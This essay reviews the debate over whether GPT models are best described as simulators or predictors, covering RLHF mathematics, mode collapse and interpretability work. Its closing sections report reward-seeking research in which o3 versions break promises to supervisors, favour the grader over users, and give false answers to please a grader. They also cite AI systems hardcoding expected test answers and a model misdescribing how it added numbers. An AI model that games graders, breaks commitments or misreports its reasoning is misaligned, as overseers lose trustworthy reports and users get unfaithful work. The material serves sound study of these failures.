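Suppose one line reads "2021, 43, 47". The writer only had to choose 43 and 47 and multiply them. A predictor comes to 2021 first and has to factor it. If the writer chooses at random among the 21 two-digit primes, a network that ignores the product can give the next number a probability of only 1/21, for a loss of 3.04 nats. A network that can factor 2021 divides its probability between 43 and 47, for a loss of 0.69. Training therefore rewards an ability that the writer didn't need. (Yudkowsky did not expect GPT to manage this with large primes.)

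Much ordinary text has the same feature. A news story reports the day's events, which perhaps nobody was clever enough to predict. Somebody may spend an hour writing a rap battle, while the network has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps.

Yudkowsky also applied the point to mistakes. In his example, someone makes up words and says, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Saying "mongo" takes no skill, but a mind that had given it a 20% probability beforehand would have to know the speaker extraordinarily well. He compared such a mind to an actress who correctly guesses which mistakes a person will make. It could play the speaker convincingly, errors included, without being prone to those errors itself.

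This is a better argument that a predictor can surpass its sources than Janus's mistaken Decision Transformer example. It also counts against the mechanistic reading. Yudkowsky thought it would be surprising if GPTs thought the way people do, because they solve a different and harder problem. He concluded by calling them predictors instead of imitators or simulators.

The argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is about GPT's training task, not how any network performs it. One commenter agreed that a perfect predictor would gain almost nothing by copying human steps of thought, but expected AI to transform the world long before anyone built one. Whether a merely good predictor copies those steps was therefore an empirical question. A reviewer complained in 2024 that the argument supports the modest claim that GPT's training task is prediction, while the title and last line make a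 stronger claim about what GPT is.

Another critic objected to Yudkowsky's statement that GPT's task is harder than being a human. The critic argued that people also have to predict things, such as what their eyes will register next, and that nobody does it perfectly, so which task is harder depends on how well each must be done. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the weaker claim that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. A supporter of the behavioural reading can accept this, since Janus also thought that a predictor could outdo its sources.

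### The review of January 2024

Each winter, LessWrong's users review posts from an earlier year, and the 2023–24 review included *Simulators*. On 8 January 2024, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the site, wrote that the post's "core thesis is wrong" and that he had seen many people draw confident, mistaken conclusions from it.

To Habryka, a simulator is something that learns how a system changes from one moment to the next, then applies that rule repeatedly until it reaches the time in question. He doubted that GPT-4 predicts text this way. A network that simulated the whole Earth, including the people who wrote its training text, could predict that text perfectly, but it would need far more computing power than GPT-4 has.

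He gave the example of a page with a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to the text. The writer started with the text, computed the hash, and put the hash first on the page. A network that retraced the writer's steps would have to start with a text it hasn't seen yet. Habryka expected GPT to do some simulating but also a lot of plain problem-solving. He compared GPT to an actor who reads up on the period, works out in advance which scenes will be difficult, and solves a problem in his own way before putting the solution into the character's words.

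Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, replied that Habryka had missed the point. He agreed that language models probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, and that there might be a better word than Janus's "simulator". But he argued that Bostrom's categories of AI (oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools) had not prepared anyone for a system that acquires intelligence by copying it from data. He thought this was the most surprising development in AI for years, whatever people called it.

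Steiner, a critic in 2022, now defended the essay by listing statements that people get wrong. The table paraphrases three of them, with the versions he considered correct in the middle column and those he considered mistaken in the right-hand column.

| Statement | Behavioural reading | Mechanistic reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT is a simulator | The text is the state of a small world, and GPT supplies the rule that extends it | GPT holds a picture of the real Earth and runs it forward to find the next word |
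| GPT can simulate many people | Its rule can keep many kinds of human-like text going, as gravity allows many orbits | A simulated person inside GPT thinks, and GPT turns the thoughts into words |
| Characters know things, GPT doesn't | How easily a fact comes out depends on the text so far | GPT tracks what each person on Earth knows |

Habryka replied that he had never thought GPT was simulating the Earth. He objected that the behavioural reading ruled out so little. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, also looks ahead move by move, and calling it a simulator doesn't help predict its play. Steiner answered that AlphaZero can't take over one of Magnus Carlsen's games after 20 moves and continue in his style. AlphaZero's training pushes it towards good moves in every game, while GPT's training preserves the differences between players.

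Rohin Shah offered a more definite prediction. He suggested working out which real process most likely produced the text so far, then expecting a base model to write what that process would write next. He admitted that this is false if taken literally, since GPT won't factor a large number just because the author of the page could, but he still thought it a good first approximation.

Habryka objected that this only describes how developers train the model. He also listed conclusions that people had drawn from the simulator idea and that he thought unwarranted or already false:

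- base models can't be aware of their own situation;
- language models can't do better than people at any task;
- making models larger is safe, because it only makes the simulation more accurate.

He added that GPT's knowledge covers more subjects than any living person's, so no real process could have produced some of its text. Shah replied that he was talking only about base models, which do have difficulty combining kinds of knowledge that one writer rarely has together. His example was a rap that describes the benefits of giving blood and is also careful with the evidence. To get such a rap from a base model, a user often has to write a prompt that implies an unusual author who could do both.

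By the end of this exchange, Habryka and Shah mostly agreed. Habryka no longer thought Shah had drawn any of the mistaken conclusions, and Shah agreed that many other readers had. Both objected to LessWrong's reference page on the subject, which said that language models simulate "the mechanics underlying our world".

Shah had also reviewed nine reasons Janus gave for choosing the word, and judged seven basically correct. He called the ninth, that a model must simulate something in order to do anything at all, "either false or vacuous". The claim is trivially true of GPT if simulating only means producing text, but there is no good reason to believe it if simulating means running an internal model of some process.

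### Does it explain anything?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, found the essay "fairly uninteresting" in the same round of reviews. In his view, saying that GPT-4 gave an answer because it was simulating somebody who would give it doesn't explain how the network works. But he credited Janus with pointing out how wrong earlier speculation about oracles and agents had been.

Turner also cited evidence from 2023 that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model might learn that a certain composer wrote a certain opera, yet be unable to say who wrote the opera. He thought an intelligent being inside the network would remember the fact in both directions. One reader answered that people have the same trouble, since they find it easier to recall what a foreign word means than to produce the word from its meaning. Another asked where Janus had claimed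 that such a being existed. Turner's evidence therefore counts somewhat against one mechanistic picture, in which a being inside the network decides what to write, but it doesn't affect the behavioural reading.

His complaint about explanation is fair when applied to the behavioural reading, which doesn't describe how the network works. But a description can be useful without explaining the mechanism. In the same review, nostalgebraist wrote that the sentence "it seems like you aren't thinking of GPT as a simulator!" now replaced a whole collection of separate arguments. People kept failing to distinguish between the full range of what a model can simulate, its response to one particular prompt, and the behaviour that OpenAI's later training rewards. Readers tended to agree with this correction and then make the same mistakes again.

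### Where "simulator" claims more than "predictor"

In their own review of *Simulators*, Janus wrote that people who found controversial claims in it had mostly misunderstood it. One admirer went further in a 2024 essay on whether language models deserve moral concern, writing that after nearly two years they had yet to see anyone disagree with *Simulators*. A commenter, violet hour, pointed to Habryka and Turner as counterexamples.

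Even the behavioural reading includes one disputable claim, that text generated by a good predictor will resemble its training text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, challenged this in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (February 2023). He imagined adding to a model's vocabulary a marker that never occurs in real text. The model gives the marker a 1% probability at every step until it appears, and from then on writes only the marker.

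On real text, the marker costs the model very little. Every other token gets 99% of its former probability, so the loss per token rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But in a rollout of 1,000 tokens, the chance that the marker appears at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

Nearly every long rollout would end in a row of markers. The model's designers could also make it do something else after the first marker without changing its score on real text. So a model can be excellent at predicting text and still be very bad at simulating.

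Greenblatt gave another example where the loss doesn't rise at all. Suppose every training text starts with a 30-token hash of the 30 random tokens that follow. A network can easily check whether the two match, but it can't write a hash and then find a text to go with it. When it generates such a text, the hash won't match the tokens after it, so the network could recognise its own writing and output anything from then on. This fills a gap in the earlier argument by showing how a network that predicts real text perfectly well but steers its own might tell the two apart.

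Both cases are invented, and neither suggests that GPT-3 has a secret marker. But Greenblatt thought the gap was obvious in practice, because models sampled at temperature 1 commonly got stuck in repetition that real text hardly ever contains. He wasn't confident that this explanation was right.

His other objection was that a prediction isn't a single simulation. He gave code-davinci-002 a news story that begins with the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned about a 90% probability to the story being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, but it could not determine which of the paper's writers wrote it or in what year. Its probabilities for the next word combine all of these possibilities. A commenter had always taken "simulation" to mean a range of possible worlds that narrows as the text grows. Greenblatt agreed that Janus meant this, but said that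 people usually mean something else by the word. Hubinger and colleagues had similar reasons for using the term "predictive models" in their work on conditioning.

Steiner conceded that thinking of GPT as a "simulator" gives predictions no more accurate than those from careful thinking about the next token. He valued the term because it combines several ideas in one word, which helps when writing a prompt for a base model. It saves time in working out what a prompt implies, but it is most likely to mislead when used to infer how the network works.

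### What the network does inside

People argued about the mechanistic reading for a long time with very little evidence. *Implications of simulators*, adapted from a class paper, proposes that one part of a model selects a simulation and separate machinery runs it, though its author was not very confident about this. Another LessWrong essay, *Lenses, metaphors and meaning*, describes the simulator view as a top-down analysis, which people test by looking at a model's outward behaviour. Such tests can't settle how the network works, because very different machinery can produce the same text.

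GPT-3's size alone makes it unlikely to contain a working copy of even one human brain, which the most literal reading of "simulator" would require. The commenter who compared GPT to GraphCast noted that a human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or one for about every 570 synapses. A parameter and a synapse aren't equivalent, but GPT-3 also has to store information about history, cookery and everything else it can write about.

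Experiments on role-play suggest something closer to Yudkowsky's actress. In the 2026 study that had models play figures such as Darwin, prompting changed what the models asserted but barely changed the internal readings of which statements were true. If a network worked by running a Victorian mind, one might expect those readings to shift with the character's beliefs. Networks do seem to represent who is speaking, as the proposal that characters correspond to stable regions of internal activity implies. But something can represent a character without thinking, as a novelist's notes do.

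*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced some of the steps between a prompt and a reply in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is an assistant, not a base model. Asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Internal features associated with "rabbit" had become active before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Human poets often choose the rhyme first too, so in this case the network's method has something in common with theirs.

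To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the last digit, then combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The explanation was a convincing simulation of somebody who learned addition at school, but the network had not added the numbers that way. Other calculations may work differently, since the researchers' method for studying the model gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

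## Does the description survive further training?

*Simulators* described models trained only to predict text, but most people who used a language model from late 2022 onwards used ChatGPT or another assistant with further training. In the comments, Alex Lawsen was surprised that the essay contained so little about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

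Lawsen sketched several effects RLHF might have on a simulator. It might make certain characters appear more often without changing which characters the model can produce, which would be fairly harmless. More worryingly, the characters might become more capable, or the simulator description might stop applying. The network might also come to represent the reward itself. It could then produce characters who sincerely accept correction and others who only pretend to, and which kind it produced would matter a great deal.

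Janus replied that the question was a very high priority, and mentioned a mathematical result that seems to support the harmless answer.

### Reward as evidence about who is speaking

The result comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They first consider training that only maximises reward. The best possible model under this objective always writes the single highest-scoring text. This would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, because the objective doesn't reward keeping the original model's variety. They consider this a failure because people wouldn't want a model that can write only its best sentence.

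Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *p*₀ is the original model, *p* the new one and *r*(*x*) the reward for a text *x*, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, and is zero only if they are identical. The number *b* sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model is

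$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{b}\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats, is short. Solving this formula for *r*(*x*) and substituting the answer into the objective turns it into *b* ln *Z* − *b* KL(*p*‖*p*\*). Only the last term depends on *p*, and it is best when *p* equals *p*\*.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model supplying the prior probabilities and the reward acting as evidence. Suppose either of two librarians, one patient and one sarcastic, could answer a prompt. The original model gives the patient one a probability of 10% and the sarcastic one 90%. Everything the patient librarian says earns a reward of 1, and everything the sarcastic one says earns 0.

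| Penalty strength *b* | Weight of the patient librarian | Weight of the sarcastic librarian | Probability of the patient librarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 2,203 | 0.9 | 99.96% |

The patient librarian becomes more common but otherwise behaves as before. If they recommended novels 60% of the time and poetry 40%, they still do, because both recommendations earn the same reward. This is Lawsen's harmless possibility, in which the model at the optimum is still a simulator, with different odds for its characters.

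Filtering a model's outputs can have a similar effect without training. If someone discards every text that contains a swear word and samples again, the remaining texts keep their original proportions relative to one another. Korbak and colleagues treat this filtering as another way of sampling from an updated model. A Loom user who prunes branches by a fixed rule does much the same by hand.

### Small penalties and early stopping

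Janus accepted the mathematics but gave two reasons why it didn't describe the assistants that companies were building. The first was that the penalties were tiny or perhaps absent. Janus cited a paper from Anthropic that used a weight of 0.001, which amounts to updating on the same evidence 1,000 times.

With a penalty that weak, accidental differences in reward have large effects. Suppose a model is asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, starts with equal probabilities, and gets 0.01 more reward for 97 than for any other number. If *b* is 1, the probability of 97 rises from 0.99% to 1.00%. If *b* is 0.001, its odds rise about 22,000-fold, and the best possible model outputs 97 more than 99% of the time. Differences of this size are quite likely, because a reward model only estimates what people prefer. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, the people making the comparisons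 agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model that scores one answer at a time also can't reward variety across answers.

Janus's other reason was that developers stop training long before the model reaches the optimum, so its behaviour depends partly on what it learned along the way. Hubinger and colleagues likewise reported that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a certain distance from the original model.

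These two departures have opposite effects. A tiny penalty puts the optimum very far from the original model, but early stopping keeps the model from reaching it. The formula therefore shows that RLHF can leave a simulator intact, but it doesn't predict whether a particular assistant is still one.

### "Are bugs real?"

Janus thought the models with further training that they had used were often almost deterministic, rather than behaving like the original model with some characters made more likely. They published their observations in *Mysteries of mode collapse* in November 2022. The term "mode collapse" comes from image-generating adversarial networks, which sometimes produce only a few kinds of picture.

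Most of the observations come from comparing davinci, the base GPT-3, with text-davinci-002. davinci gave a wide range of replies to the question "Are bugs real?" text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, even at temperature 1, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. At 99% per token, a model that has just written the most likely 20-token sentence has an 82% chance of writing it again. At 50% per token, the chance is about one in a million.

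Random numbers were a cleaner test. When Janus asked for a number between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. A simulator could also show a strong preference, because people are bad at choosing random numbers. Janus therefore wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still strongly favoured one result, usually the highest, which would fit a loaded die or a dishonest speaker but not the prompt.

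A lower temperature also makes a model repetitive, so some people suggested that training had merely had the same effect. But changing the temperature never changes which token is the most likely, and the two models had different favourite numbers. (Janus thought text-davinci-002 was probably built on a different base model, code-davinci-002, but that model's random numbers were much like davinci's.)

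Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety, either. At 1.4 the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. To see how this can happen, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99.91%, one sensible alternative has 0.05%, and 40,000 absurd tokens share the remaining 0.04%. At a temperature of 2, the absurd tokens together get about 80%, while the sensible alternative still gets less than half a percent.

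Janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue. In one test, they inserted a remark that some people believe in bugs because they naively mistake shadows for substance. The model accommodated the remark, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, saying that it is up to the individual to decide. Janus called such endings attractors and hadn't found any like them in the base model.

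A tester would look for this convergence in a network with a goal of its own, like the GPT model that steered stories towards wedding parties. Janus wrote that text-davinci-002 was "not an engine for rendering consistent worlds anymore" and that its behaviour looked more like a goal-directed agent's, but added that they didn't yet know what this meant. A memorised template for awkward questions would also keep returning to the same ending, even if the network had no goal.

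A different prompt could recover some of the lost variety. When text-davinci-002 imitated a Python interpreter, its random numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's. It had given other users interchangeable phrases about straight and curved lines when describing the shapes of letters, but it described them fairly well when the prompt included examples that each used a different approach. In these cases the model still had the ability, but an ordinary question no longer brought it out.

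### The wrong training method

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the title of *Mysteries of mode collapse*. On 19 November they published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because several credible sources had told them that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. Before that, Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody had contradicted them.

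OpenAI soon explained that it had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI said those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied the narrowness from them, but Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained them.

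The observations of text-davinci-002 still stand, but they aren't evidence about RLHF. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (March 2023), researchers at Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and found that it no longer preferred 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently spread its probabilities more widely than text-davinci-003. The researchers suggested that RLHF's penalty for diverging from the original model may prevent a collapse that ordinary fine-tuning allows.

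They also reran a story prompt from the original post, in which a lawyer represents the chatbot LaMDA. Janus had found it strange that text-davinci-002 kept having the lawyer walk out early. The lawyer also walked out in six of ten continuations from davinci. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, but the result suggests that walking out was a more likely continuation than Janus had assumed.

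Gwern Branwen doubted that RLHF was harmless. He found text-davinci-003 much narrower than its predecessor at poetry, and objected that the researchers had measured variety one token at a time. The model whose stories always ended at a wedding might still have had many possible words at every step, so its probabilities could look normal. He suggested comparing the meanings of whole samples. One of the researchers had tried this, but the measure rated similar replies as very different. They also acknowledged that OpenAI had reported that GPT-4's probabilities became less accurate after RLHF.

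"Mode collapse" later became a general name for the loss of variety after training on people's preferences. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, cites models that refuse to write poems without rhymes and image generators with a recognisable "look". Further training can clearly narrow a model's output, but it is less clear how much of this comes from reinforcement learning, since the best-documented case of 2022 turned out not to involve RLHF.

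### The assistant as a selected character

In 2026 Anthropic's researchers proposed the persona selection model, a more definite version of Lawsen's harmless possibility. In this account, a network learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, according to *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning shifts the network towards whichever persona best explains the new examples. This is close to Korbak and colleagues' idea of reward as evidence.

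*Story Imprinting* tests the idea by fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters. The stories provide no direct evidence of what the assistant is like, but the assistant picked up traits from characters it resembled. This would be hard to explain if the assistant had nothing in common with the characters the network writes about.

Another study, *Whether, Not Which* (2026), found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in versions trained to follow instructions. Later training rearranged this information but didn't create it. The researchers count this as support for the persona selection model, but the support is fairly weak, because a model that had become something quite different from a simulator would probably still use what it had learned about emotions from its original training text.

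"Selected" may also suggest that a finished character was waiting in the base model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the result may value things its developers never intended. Korbak and colleagues' formula allows for this, because strong enough training can make a character dominant even if the base model almost never produces it. If the base model produced a certain mixture of traits only once in a million attempts, then with a reward of 1 and a *b* of 0.05, the best possible model would produce it 99.8% of the time.

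*Many Are My Names* (2026) presents evidence that the assistant isn't just another character. The researchers strengthened individual features of a model's internal activity while it was speaking as the assistant, playing a role at a user's request, or writing a character in a story. Some features in an early layer turned a requested role into an overeager assistant or made it describe itself as an AI. Those features had no effect on story characters, although some features in later layers did. A requested role therefore seems to have a connection to the assistant that a story character lacks, more like a part the assistant is playing. This doesn't show that the assistant has goals of its own, but it fits poorly with the idea that a neutral network produces the assistant just as it produces any other character.

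### Training a model to please its grader

The main argument against the network having its own goal was that training doesn't reward a base model for steering towards easier text. Reinforcement learning also weakens this argument, because it scores the model on text the model wrote and so rewards it for steering towards whatever scores well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training teaches a model to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour because, if the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader will act the same way as one that aims to follow the developers' intentions.

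Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI gave models false beliefs about what the grader and users prefer. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If a copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, that is evidence of reward-seeking. The preferences must conflict because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

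The method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the model broke the promise.

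| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted honesty accounts for most of the difference. Its honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would be rewarded. In a simpler example, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, and it answered 4 when a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers.

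To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

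A proponent of the simulator view could reply that training has selected a character who wants good marks. The experiment can't rule this out, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, and a network playing such a character would behave the same way. They did rule out simple imitation of the documents, because the documents describe what graders reward but never how AI models react.

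Evidence from inside a network bears more directly on Lawsen's suggestion that training might create a representation of the reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal patterns for tasks that were easier or harder to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. Lawsen had worried that a network with a representation of the reward might support both sincere and deceptive characters, and this finding doesn't show which kind an assistant is.

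These results don't carry over directly to every assistant. The o3 versions had no safety training, and most of the tests involved code, where automated graders are common. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to vary with the situation, so a model might try to satisfy the user in an ordinary chat and think about its grader when a task resembles its training. Still, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code instead of solving the problem. It describes this behaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like that of a system that wants to do well in training and evaluations.
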